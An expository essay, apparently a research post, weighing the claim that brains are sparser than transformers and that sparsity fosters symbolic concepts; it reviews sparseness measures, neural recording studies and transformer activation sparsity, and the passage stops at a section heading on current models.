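# Sparsity in Brains and Transformers, and Whether It Helps in Learning Symbolic Concepts

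## The argument and how sparsity is measured

Sparsity, in the study of brains and artificial neural networks, means that only a few of a system's many parts are active, connected or nonzero. Neuroscientists have long held that most nerve cells in a brain are inactive at any moment and that each connects directly to only a tiny share of the others. Engineers have built the same property into artificial networks, mainly to save computation, since a machine can in principle skip every multiplication by zero. Researchers also study sparsity for its possible role in learning. People learn concepts such as "wheel" or "larger than" and reuse them in new situations, while artificial networks often rely on statistical regularities that fail outside their training data. One common explanation for this difference is sparsity, because a system that must describe each situation with a few active parts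 has to find parts worth reusing.

The explanation usually takes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as its contrast. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Brains are sparser than transformers.
2. Sparse systems tend to form symbolic concepts, meaning internal items with a stable meaning that the system can reuse and combine by rule in new contexts.
3. Symbolic concepts protect a learner against spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the answer that hold in the training data but not in general (grass in photographs of cows, say).
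4. Sparsity therefore helps to explain why people generalise better than transformers do.

The conclusion assumes that people generalise better, which can itself be tested. The argument also requires "sparse" to mean the same thing in both premises. Suppose brains were sparse only in their energy use, while concepts came from describing the world with few features at a time. Both premises would then be true in some sense, but the conclusion would not follow.

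Premise 1 has the most advocates. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) starts from the claim that only a small percentage of a brain's neurons fire at any time, whereas deep networks use every neuron for every input. It adds that artificial networks are also less robust than brains. But the paper's own measurements weaken the contrast in sparsity. On average, only 3.0% of the units inside the feed-forward layers of T5-Base, a trained language model, were nonzero for a given input, and 6.3% were nonzero in a vision transformer.

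Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021) assert the premise for both activity and connections in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*. They work at Numenta, a California company that models its AI on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. They say that fewer than 2% of neocortical neurons fire for any given input, and that the density of local connections is often below 5%. They also cite work that links sparsity to the brain's ability to form useful representations. This gives some support to premise 2, though a representation can be useful without being symbolic.

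*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, supports premise 1 by describing highly sparse activations as a hallmark that distinguishes biological networks from artificial ones. Bricken's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, softens that contrast by treating sparsity as common to brains and AI. It also describes sparsity as a key ingredient of attention, memory and learning, which supports a claim related to premise 2.

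*Sparse Efficiency vs. Superposition*, a 2026 post by the user hillz on the forum LessWrong, presents the energy version of premise 1. It contrasts the dense, uniform training of frontier models with a brain that uses different circuits for different tasks and consumes about 5 megawatt-hours over 28 years. However, hillz sees a drawback to sparsity for learning. Hillz attributes much of the power of dense networks to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, and expects a model split into isolated parts to lose some of that benefit.

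None of these authors extends the argument to premise 3. Li and colleagues come closest. They report that transformers that keep only their largest activations are more robust to wrong training labels and corrupted inputs, but they don't claim that concepts are the reason.

### Neurons and transformers

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Each spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it raises or lowers the chance that the receiving cell will spike. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes their strength. No clock divides the brain's activity into steps. Because all of a cell's spikes look much alike, neuroscientists usually describe a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

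A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in T5-Base. This list is called the token's residual stream, and every layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens by adding a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens to each token's stream. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately. The two kinds of layer alternate, and one run through all of them is called a forward pass. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, while activations are computed anew for each input. Weights correspond loosely to synapses, and activations to firing rates.

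Studies of activity in transformers usually look inside the feed-forward layer. Li and colleagues write its computation as

f(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the token's residual stream and each i stands for one artificial neuron, of which T5-Base has 3,072 per layer. The neuron multiplies x by its input weights kᵢ, entry by entry, and sums the products. The function σ turns the sum into the neuron's activation. The layer then adds up the output weights vᵢ of all its neurons, each scaled by that neuron's activation. With a common choice of σ, called ReLU, every negative sum becomes zero, and a neuron at zero contributes nothing.

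Other choices of σ are smoother and almost never give exactly zero. The vision transformer originally used one of these, GELU. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to count zeros, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The residual stream does not pass through σ, and nearly all of its entries are nonzero. A figure like 3.0% therefore applies only to one place in the network and one choice of σ.

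### Activity, connections, parameters and energy

Writers on sparsity switch between four quantities. *Activity sparsity* means that only a small fraction of neurons or units are active at a time. *Connection sparsity* means that most possible connections, whether synapses or weights, are absent or zero. *Parameter use* is the share of a system's stored weights that take part in processing one input. *Energy use* is measured in joules. These quantities tend to vary together in a brain, because a silent neuron sends nothing across its synapses, but in a machine one can easily change without the others.

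The T5 layer above has sparse activity, but this saves no computation on standard hardware. The processor still multiplies the output weights of silent neurons by zero, so much of the work is wasted, as Li and colleagues point out. With 3% of its neurons active, the layer still needs slightly more than half of its weights. It has to apply every neuron's input weights to find out which neurons are silent, so only the silent neurons' output weights are unnecessary.

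Connection sparsity also yields smaller gains in practice than in principle. Engineers can prune a network by setting its least important weights to zero, though every unit in the pruned network may still be active. Hunter and colleagues note that on ordinary processors, removing 95% of the weights typically makes a network less than four times faster, because the remaining weights sit in irregular places and the processor has to look up each one. In a test on matrices with 96% zeros, they measured about a twofold gain, compared with the 25-fold gain expected from the reduction in arithmetic alone. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure, they arranged the nonzero weights to suit the circuitry, made the activity sparse as well, and achieved gains of up to a hundredfold in throughput and energy efficiency.

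In a mixture of experts, a type of transformer, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so it uses only a small share of the model's parameters. But the weights inside each expert can all be nonzero, and the units of the chosen experts can all be active. Energy use can also fall without a change in any kind of sparsity, as when an operator moves the same dense model to a more efficient chip, so a brain's energy use is weak evidence about how it represents things.

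### Population and lifetime sparseness

Researchers measure even the sparsity of activity in several ways, and "sparse" covers a wide range between two extremes. Rolls (2017), in *Cortical coding*, defines a local code as one in which a single neuron carries all the information about whether a given thing is present. A famous example is the "grandmother cell", which would fire only at the sight of one's grandmother. The other extreme is a fully distributed code, in which about half of all on-off neurons are active for any one stimulus. In a sparse distributed code, several neurons are active, but well under half.

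The choice of code affects how many things a population of neurons can represent. Ten on-off neurons can distinguish 10 things with a local code, 45 if exactly two neurons fire for each, and 1,024 if every combination is allowed. The choice also affects generalisation, which according to Rolls depends on overlap, because similar inputs activate many of the same neurons and so produce similar outputs downstream. A purely local code, the sparsest possible, has no overlap and so loses this kind of generalisation. An advocate of premise 2 therefore cannot simply say that sparser is better.

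Real neurons give graded responses, and to count the active ones an experimenter needs a cut-off. The theorists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls proposed a ratio that does without one:

a = (mean r)² / mean(r²)

Here r is the response, for example a firing rate. If a share p of the units respond equally and the rest are silent, a equals p, so that the ratio extends the idea of "fraction active" to graded responses. Testolin, De Filippo De Grazia and Zorzi (2017), in *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, count among its advantages that it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of responses, and they apply it to artificial networks as well. A *low* value of a means a sparse code, which is a standing source of confusion, because some authors call a itself "the sparseness". William Vinje and Jack Gallant turned the scale round and stretched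 it to run from 0 to 1:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

with n the number of responses. S is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one of them differs from zero.

If nine of ten units respond at 1 and the tenth responds at 10, the mean response is 1.9 and its square is 3.61. The mean of the squares is (9 × 1 + 100)/10 = 10.9. So a is 3.61/10.9, or about 0.33, and S is 0.67/0.9, or about 0.74. An experimenter who counts any response at all would report that all ten units are active and the code is dense, while one who counts only responses above half the maximum would report that one unit in ten is active.

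A third might decide that the 1s are background firing and subtract them. That leaves nine zeros and a 9, and S rises to 1. Recordings show the same effect. Rolls describes how 14 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that responds to faces and objects, responded to 68 images. Their mean a was 0.65 using raw firing rates and 0.33 after subtracting the spontaneous rate. Rolls adds that the true value must be much lower, because at least ten times as many neurons in the area responded to none of the images and were left out of the calculation.

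An untrained network provides a useful comparison for the 0.33 figure. Li and colleagues found that about half of the units in a transformer's feed-forward layer are nonzero before training. If the sums that enter ReLU follow a bell curve centered on zero, a is 1/π, or about 0.32. A random layer can therefore score almost the same as a set of responsive neurons in a monkey's visual cortex.

Studies also differ in the threshold they use to count a neuron as active. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) recorded from about a thousand neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) of each of two macaques. They counted a neuron as strongly active when its response exceeded half of its own highest response to any of 2,250 images. A typical image strongly activated about 0.5% of the neurons. Under that rule, the nine quiet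 units in the worked example would all count as strongly active if 1 were their highest response.

The formulas for a and S also don't specify which responses to compare. *Population sparseness* compares all the units' responses to one stimulus, while *lifetime sparseness* compares one unit's responses to all the stimuli. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) observe that earlier experimenters and modellers seem to have treated the two as interchangeable. This was convenient because a single electrode can measure lifetime sparseness but not population sparseness.

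Lifetime S and population S can differ by as much as 1, the full range of the measure. If ten units all stay silent for nine stimuli and all fire equally for the tenth, each unit is perfectly selective, with a lifetime S of 1, but the population response to the tenth stimulus has an S of 0. If instead one unit fires equally for every stimulus and the other nine never fire, every population response has an S of 1, but the active unit has a lifetime S of 0 and its firing carries no information about which stimulus is present. Rolls reports that the two measures agree closely in several areas of the monkey brain, as expected if neurons respond independently of one another. They can differ in artificial networks. Testolin and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns the structure of its input without labels, on a spatial coding task. With no pressure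 towards sparsity, these networks had an average a of 0.56 for single units across stimuli and 0.28 for the population.

Premise 2 seems to need both measures to be high, because a unit that stands for a concept should respond to few things, and a scene should call up few concepts. It may also need something that neither measure captures. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, warn that sparse activity in a brain area does not show that the area uses *sparse coding*, a theoretical scheme in which a network learns a set of building blocks and can reconstruct any input from a few of them. Activity can even become less sparse while a model learns a sparse code (*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*).

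### The time window

How sparse neural activity appears depends on the length of the time window used to measure it. Suppose each neuron in a large population fires at random, with an average of one spike per second. The chance that a neuron spikes at least once in a window is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of spikes per window. About 1% of the neurons would therefore be active in a 10-millisecond window, which is very sparse, and about 63% in a one-second window, which is quite dense.

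The ratio a has the same weakness. Suppose all the neurons in this population are identical and respond equally to every stimulus. Averaged over a long recording, their responses are equal and a is 1, the least sparse value possible. In a single short window, however, most neurons fire no spikes and a few fire one, so a is m/(1 + m).

| Window | Neurons with at least one spike | a in a single window |
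|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1% | 0.01 |
| 20 ms | 2% | 0.02 |
| 100 ms | 10% | 0.09 |
| 400 ms | 33% | 0.29 |
| 1 s | 63% | 0.50 |

Chance alone makes responses look sparse when they are measured in short windows. Averaging over many repetitions of a stimulus removes this effect, but not every study averages. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* computes lifetime sparseness from the spikes in single 100-millisecond windows, and therefore cautions that the result does not depend on stimulus preference alone.

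Studies measure responses over very different lengths of time. Tang and colleagues showed each image for one second. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, a study of neurons in the visual cortex of cats, gives S for windows from 1 to 100 milliseconds. Its main figures, 83% for a moving natural image and 65% for a drifting grating, use windows of 13.3 milliseconds. The researchers based that length on the display's refresh rate and on an earlier experiment that had used the same length. Responses to sound can be short. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that many neurons in rats changed their firing in only one of three periods during and after a sound. Such a neuron counts as active when the window covers the whole trial, but as inactive in most shorter windows.

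Comparing brains with transformers therefore requires deciding which window corresponds to one forward pass. The shortest candidate comes from matching each layer of the network to a stage of the visual system. Neurons in V1 begin to respond 40 to 50 milliseconds after an image appears, and those in the anterior inferior temporal cortex after 80 to 100 milliseconds. Rolls infers that each stage in between needs only 15 to 30 milliseconds. At one spike per second, 1.5 to 3% of neurons fire in that time. In favour of short windows, Rolls reports that 50 milliseconds of firing held 84.4% of the information available in 400 milliseconds about which of four faces a monkey had seen. With 20 faces the figure was 65%, so the later spikes add information. The same neurons also keep firing for 200 to 300 milliseconds after a 16-millisecond flash. A short window captures only part of this activity,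 which Rolls attributes to a short-term memory in the cortical circuits.

If a forward pass is matched to the whole sweep from eye to recognition, the window is about 100 milliseconds, and 10% of neurons are active within it. For language, a token perhaps best matches a word. A listener hears a few words per second, so each word lasts 300 or 400 milliseconds, and between a quarter and a third of neurons are active in that time. No experiment can determine the correct window, because nothing in a brain corresponds exactly to a forward pass. A brain's signals loop back through the same neurons many times, whereas each unit in a transformer computes one activation per token.

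The transformer's figure also depends on the window over which activity is counted. Li and colleagues count active units for each token separately. If a unit is active for 3% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it has a 95% chance of being active at least once in a passage of 100 tokens. A count of brain activity over the seconds a person takes to read a sentence should be compared with this second figure, because comparing it with the 3% would make the transformer look far sparser than the brain.

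## How many neurons are active in a brain at once

Published estimates of the share of active neurons range from below 1% to more than half, even within the macaque primary visual cortex. Much of the spread comes from how experimenters record neurons and what they count as a response.

### Counts in sensory cortex

The lowest figure comes from Tang and colleagues' experiment on macaques. They used two-photon calcium imaging, in which a laser microscope films every cell in a thin sheet of tissue. The neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. The sheet was in layer 2 of V1, near the surface, and contained 1,225 responsive neurons in one monkey and 982 in the other. On average, an image drove 6.0 neurons (0.49%) in the first monkey and 4.1 (0.42%) in the second above half their peak response.

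Tang and colleagues also counted the images that strongly activated each neuron, which averaged 0.49% and 0.41% of the images. These figures match the average percentages of neurons that each image strongly activated, because both averages divide the same number of strong responses by the same number of neuron-image pairs. Apart from rounding, they would agree in any data set, although Tang and colleagues present the match as a sign that population and lifetime sparseness occur together.

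The half-peak rule makes the code look sparser. A neuron that fires 40 spikes per second for one image and 15 for each of a thousand others counts as active only for the first, because 15 is less than half of 40. Adding images makes the rule stricter, since a larger set is more likely to contain one that raises the neuron's peak, and therefore the threshold.

The weaker responses carry information too. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that predicts which of the 2,250 images the monkey saw from the neurons' responses. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell by about half, to 28% and 21%. To reach 99% of the accuracy they got with all the responses, they had to keep the top 40% in one monkey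 and the top 30% in the other. But without the top 5%, the decoder did little better than chance. A few cells therefore provide much of the information the decoder uses to identify an image, but around a third of the population contributes some.

*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* recorded spikes from one neuron at a time in awake rats, using a glass pipette pressed against the cell. This cell-attached method can find neurons that hardly ever fire, because the experimenter detects a cell by touch. The rats heard tones, frequency sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of neurons raised their firing by more than 20 spikes per second, or one extra spike per window. About 10% showed any statistically significant increase in firing to tones or sweeps, and a smaller share showed a decrease. Half of the neurons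 did not respond to any of the sounds played.

Firing rates also varied widely from cell to cell. Of the 145 neurons tested with tones, 16% produced half of all the spikes. In *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, Barth and Poulet also report that a minority of neurons fires most of the spikes across primary sensory cortex. Most cells therefore fire well below the average rate, so the average can be misleading.

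Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, imaged several hundred V1 neurons at a time in mice viewing 200 natural images. They counted a neuron as responding to an image if its signal rose significantly and by more than 10%. In anaesthetised and awake mice respectively, 2.5% and 1.5% of neurons responded to a typical image, while 85% and 82% responded to at least one. When anaesthetised mice saw moving stripes instead, 12.5% of neurons responded to each direction of movement.

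Yoshida and Ohki also calculated S, which needs no threshold, and got 0.36 for the natural images. For populations of this size, that corresponds to an a of about 0.64, the value if 64% of the cells were equally active and the rest silent. The same data can therefore give either a count of 2.5% of neurons responding or a score near the dense end of the scale, depending on whether the many small responses are included.

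### What electrodes and imaging miss

*Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared two large surveys of the visual cortex in awake mice. One survey imaged 41,578 neurons and the other recorded 11,030 with electrodes, using the same kinds of stimuli and closely matched equipment. The researchers sorted neurons by how reliably they responded to four types of stimuli: two kinds of grating, natural scenes, and films. In the imaging data, only about 10% of neurons responded reliably to all four, and the largest class responded reliably to none. In the electrode data, about 40% responded reliably to all four, and no neurons fell into the class that responded to none.

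Electrodes overstate the share of neurons that are active because they detect a neuron only when it spikes, so the count leaves out silent cells. Cells that spike rarely can also be missed, because the software that sorts spikes by cell needs many spikes to identify a cell. Siegle and colleagues estimated that their probes detected neurons at a density of 42,000 per cubic millimetre, while the known density of excitatory neurons is about 90,000. The software can also assign an active cell's spikes to a quiet neighbour, which makes the neighbour look responsive.

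Imaging has the opposite bias because it misses many spikes. A single spike lets little calcium into the cell, so its glow is easily lost in the noise, while a rapid burst produces a glow that is disproportionately bright for the number of spikes. In cells recorded with both methods at once, about three-quarters of the 100-millisecond intervals that contained spikes yielded no detectable event under the survey's standard settings. To measure this effect, Siegle and colleagues converted the electrode recordings into simulated calcium signals. The neurons then appeared more selective, and their lifetime sparseness moved most of the way towards the imaging values. The share of responsive neurons barely changed, so they attribute the gap between the two methods on that measure mainly to the cells that electrodes miss or merge.

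These biases also affect the macaque figure. Tang and colleagues report that their calcium indicator tracks firing accurately between 10 and 150 spikes per second. That range includes strong responses, but the median neuron in rat auditory cortex fires at only 2 or 3 spikes per second. Their 0.5% is therefore a good estimate of how many layer 2 cells respond near their maximum, but it doesn't reliably show how many fire at all.

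Counting all the neurons that take part in vision gives a much larger number than counting those that any one image activates. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports electrode recordings of 217 single neurons in macaque V1, of which 53% fired significantly more after an image appeared and 86% after the monkey moved its eyes to a new point. Both percentages count neurons that take part in vision, much as Yoshida and Ohki's 82% does, because the tests pooled responses to many different images. Depth in the cortex also matters. In these recordings, lifetime sparseness rose significantly during free viewing only in the upper layers, and Tang and colleagues imaged only an upper layer.

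Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, points out that activity can look sparse for reasons unrelated to the neural code. Anaesthesia may quieten the cortex, or neurons may respond to only some repetitions of a stimulus. Responses varied greatly between repetitions in Yoshida and Ohki's anaesthetised mice, where the pattern of activity on a single trial had a correlation of only 0.40 with the average pattern for the same image. But single-trial reconstructions of the image from the responsive cells had a correlation of 0.85 with their average. Cells with overlapping preferences could substitute for each other.

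### Sparse coding as a theory of visual cortex

Neuroscientists had theoretical reasons to expect low figures. Spikes cost energy, and a brain that described each scene with few of them would save it. The psychologist Daniel Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, traces the idea of sparseness to Horace Barlow in 1972 and its link with the statistics of natural scenes to David Field in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field turned it into a model that learns from images. The model describes a patch of an image as a sum of stored patterns, each multiplied by the activity of one unit, and tries to keep the following cost low:

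E = Σₓ (I(x) − Σᵢ uᵢbᵢ(x))² + λ Σᵢ C(uᵢ)

Here I(x) is the brightness of pixel x, bᵢ is the pattern that belongs to unit i, and uᵢ is that unit's activity. The first term measures how far the sum of patterns is from the real image. The second penalizes activity through a function C, such as the absolute value of uᵢ, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each image, the model first holds the patterns fixed and finds the activities that minimize the sum of the two terms. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It repeats both steps over many images.

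The patterns begin as random noise and turn into small, oriented edges and stripes. These resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, meaning the arrangements of light and dark that make those cells fire. The theory has been so influential mainly because the model learns edges without being designed to find them. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* extends the result to effects that depend on what surrounds a cell's receptive field. It also acknowledges that other models based on efficient coding reproduce some of these effects, so a good fit to V1 does not show that sparseness is the cause.

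The theory doesn't predict what percentage of neurons are active, because the modeller chooses the penalty λ, and a larger penalty leaves fewer units active. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* states that there is no obvious absolute standard for judging how sparse the cortex is. A count of 0.5% or 10% therefore cannot confirm or refute the theory by itself.

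Tracking sparseness as an animal grows up looked like a better test of whether the visual cortex learns a sparse code, since such learning might be expected to make activity sparser. Pietro Berkes and colleagues found the opposite in young ferrets watching films of natural scenes. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports simulations in which model neurons began with high firing thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, so they were almost silent at first. They became more active as they learned, but still ended up with realistic receptive fields and fairly sparse activity. Olshausen and Field's program behaved the same way when its patterns started out faint. These results reconcile the theory with the ferret data, but they also make the theory harder to test, because it can now accommodate a change in either direction.

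Graham adds that a code is sparse only for the inputs it has adapted to. The mouse data fit this claim well, because 2.5% of cells responded to a natural image and 12.5% to moving stripes. The rat data don't fit it, because natural sounds and simple tones drove similarly small shares of neurons. Graham also cites a survey of mouse visual cortex by Saskia de Vries and colleagues, who found highly sparse responses in every area and layer. But the survey used calcium imaging, which exaggerates selectivity in the way Siegle and colleagues describe.

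### The case against

None of these counts shows whether different stimuli activate different cells. If the same few neurons fired for every image, each response would be sparse but uninformative. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this *pseudosparseness*. They measure it by computing the correlation, across neurons, between the responses to two stimuli, then averaging over all pairs of stimuli. The average is 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set of cells and 1 if the pattern never changes.

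They reanalysed 15 data sets from seven areas of macaque cortex, and the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Its meaning is easiest to see if each neuron's response has a fixed part, which differs between neurons, and a part that varies independently from stimulus to stimulus. The correlation is then

r = V_fixed / (V_fixed + V_stimulus)

where V_fixed is the variance of the fixed part across neurons and V_stimulus the variance of the changing part. In V1 the pooled data from two monkeys gave 0.72 for natural images. On this reading, 72% of the variation between neurons had nothing to do with which image the monkey saw. Gratings gave the same value, and in each monkey the neurons' average responses to gratings and to natural images correlated at 0.99.

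Lehky and colleagues suspect that much of the fixed part is background firing, which varies greatly between neurons. In their model of a population of neurons, removing the differences in background firing lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.33. A wider range of stimuli lowered it further.

Defenders of sparse coding can object that the recordings covered few neurons. The largest data set had 122, and the V1 recordings with natural images had 66 and 44. If 1% of cells respond strongly to an image, a sample of 66 will usually contain one of them or none, so background firing will dominate the correlation. The electrodes used for the recordings also favour cells with a lot of background firing. The two highest values, 0.97 and 0.98, came from experiments with only eight shapes, and the model itself predicts a high index when the stimuli cover a narrow range.

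A second reply is to measure changes from background activity. Yoshida and Ohki did this in mice and found that the groups of cells responding to two different images overlapped by only 5.4%. If each image activated a random 2.5% of cells, about 2.5% of one image's cells would also respond to another, so the groups overlapped more than chance predicts but were still mostly distinct. Tang and colleagues' decoder result also suggests that different images activate different cells. Using only the top 0.5% of responses, the decoder picked the right image out of 2,250 a quarter of the time, which would hardly be possible if the same few cells always responded most strongly.

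Lehky and colleagues answer the second reply by arguing that adjusting each neuron by its own average breaks up the correlations and pushes the index artificially towards zero. The dispute then depends on whether the neurons that receive these signals can make a similar adjustment. A receiving cell gets the background spikes along with the rest. It could cancel a steady input with a higher firing threshold, but it is less clear how it could have access to the peak rate of every cell that contacts it. Tang and colleagues raise this doubt about their own half-peak rule. The evidence most naturally suggests that the cortex produces small, selective changes on top of an uneven and fairly stable background. Whether this counts as a sparse code depends on how much of the background the receiving cells can cancel.

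A neuron may contribute information even when its activity is low. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (November 2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons that the networks predicted well enough, and used the networks to predict those neurons' responses to 1.2 million images. Some neurons responded to very few images, but many had a high background rate that rose for one set of visual features and fell for another. These neurons signal something when they go quiet, which a count of strong responses would miss. The researchers saw the same arrangement in mice, and describe visual cortical neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse".

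The evidence from Karantzas and colleagues mainly concerns lifetime sparseness. They accept that population sparseness can stay high even when individual neurons respond to many things, if different neurons are active for different stimuli. Their results also depend heavily on predicted responses. For images the monkeys did see, however, the predicted and recorded skewness of each neuron's responses (their measure of lifetime sparseness) correlated at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. They too used electrodes, which probably missed the least active cells.

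*Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* (Spanne and Jörntell, 2015) makes a broader critique. It questions both the usefulness of sparseness as a measure and the experimental support for it, and argues that a sparse code's advantages come with a weaker ability to generalise. Spanne and Jörntell say that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the fast learning and large memory that others credit to sparse coding. In Lund University's *Researchers question what happens in the brain when we think*, Jörntell goes further, saying that the earlier findings in favour of a sparse coding mechanism are wrong. The doubts about the evidence are somewhat weaker now than in 2015, because Tang and colleagues and Yoshida and Ohki have since recorded hundreds of cells at once and shown that few respond strongly to any one image. The doubts about the measure have weakened less. Jörntell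 also stresses that the brain keeps a very large number of connections ready for use, but it could do so with few neurons active at a time.

### Other parts of the brain

Activity is sparser in the dentate gyrus than in sensory cortex. The dentate gyrus passes signals into the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, and most of its principal neurons are granule cells. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* ranks it among the sparsest networks known, because electrodes in foraging rodents find only a tiny minority of these cells active. Electrodes outside neurons usually miss silent cells, so recordings from inside single neurons are a useful check. *Theta-Gamma-Modulated Synaptic Currents in Hippocampal Granule Cells In Vivo* reports such recordings from rats. None of five granule cells fired in more than 15 minutes under anaesthesia, and three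 of eight fired in awake animals. The silent cells could fire, since every cell spiked when the experimenters injected current. Eight cells are too few to estimate a percentage, but they confirm that long silences are normal.

Even within the dentate gyrus, how many neurons are active depends on the type of cell. According to the review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*, mossy cells, the other main excitatory neurons there, are more active than granule cells and respond to wider areas of the space an animal moves through.

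Insects have a comparable structure, the mushroom body, where they learn to associate smells with rewards. Common estimates for fruit flies are that about 5 to 10% of its principal neurons, the Kenyon cells, respond to any one odour. This is closer to the level in rat auditory cortex than to the level in the dentate gyrus.

The cerebellum matters most for any claim about the whole brain, because its granule cells outnumber all other neurons in the human brain combined. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed theories in which very few granule cells are active at a time, which would help the cerebellum keep similar situations apart. For decades hardly anyone could test this, because the cells are so small and tightly packed that their signals are hard to separate with electrodes or microscopes. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* describes the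 first recordings from inside these cells in awake mice. The cells fired very little while the mice were at rest. Later imaging of behaving mice and zebrafish larvae showed large groups of granule cells active together, many more than expected from the classical theories. The results may differ because some animals were resting and others were moving. No percentage for a whole brain will be reliable until we know how active these cells are in ordinary behaviour.

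### A defensible range

Based on these measurements, about 0.5 to 12% of neurons in primary sensory cortex respond to any one stimulus. A neuron counts as responding if its activity rises enough to pass the experimenter's test, in windows from 50 milliseconds to a few seconds. The low end of the range is the half-peak count in macaques, and the high end is the response of anaesthetised mice to moving stripes. For natural images alone, the range is 0.5 to 2.5%.

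The share of neurons that fire at all is larger than the share that respond strongly. Before any sound was played, neurons in rat auditory cortex averaged 4.9 spikes per second, so about 0.5% of them spike in any millisecond. If spikes come at random, and rates differ between cells as much as the recordings indicate, nearly a fifth of the neurons fire at least once in 50 milliseconds and more than four-fifths do so within a second. Hunter and colleagues' figure of under 2% is therefore reasonable for strong responses to natural images, but too low for firing of any kind over the time it takes to recognise something. A count of nonzero units in a transformer includes even the faintest activity, so its closest counterpart in the brain is the share of neurons that fire at all.

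## How many units are active in a transformer at once

The share of active units in a transformer ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the network and the counting method. Activations of exactly zero are common only in feed-forward layers, and most current language models no longer have them even there.

### Exact zeros and near zeros

ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly zero, but most current models use smoother functions. SiLU, a common choice, computes

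SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

which is zero only when z itself is zero. A sum of −1 gives −0.27 and a sum of −5 gives −0.03, where ReLU would give zero for both. GELU behaves in much the same way.

The layer itself has also changed. In a *gated* layer, each unit i has two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and the layer computes

f(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The first factor, σ(gᵢ · x), is the gate. Its product with the second factor is the unit's *intermediate activation*, which replaces σ(kᵢ · x) in the older layer. A gate near zero does not guarantee a small activation. If the gate is −0.03 and the second factor is 20, the activation is −0.6. *Prox* (2026) describes the SiLU version as the most widely adopted gated layer and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. In these models, nearly every unit is nonzero for every token, so counting nonzero units is useless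 as a measure of sparsity.

### The lazy neuron finding

Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that ReLU layers become sparse during training, although the training objective doesn't penalize activity. An earlier paper had already reported sparse activations in transformers, but Li and colleagues showed how widespread they are. In T5-Base, the average share of nonzero units fell from about half before training to 2.7% at the end, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

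Larger models were sparser. In a T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their units active. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of units that were active but raised the number.

A low average could come from a few units that are always active and many that never are. To check, the researchers ran about 410,000 tokens through a trained T5 and recorded how often each unit in the first layer was active. A few were active for around half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active for less than a tenth, and every unit was active at least once. Different tokens therefore activate different units, so this layer has little of the pseudosparseness that Lehky and colleagues found in cortex.

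Other experiments by Li and colleagues are evidence against premise 2, the claim that sparse systems tend to form symbolic concepts. They trained vision transformers on photographs with random labels, and every layer still ended up with fewer than 10% of its units active. Sparsity also emerged when they replaced the photographs with random pixels, which contain no objects or parts to learn. Evidently, a network can become sparse without forming any concepts. The researchers suspect that the training process causes the sparsity, and they prove that in a simplified network the first weight updates tend to reduce the activations.

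### Critical sparsity in current models

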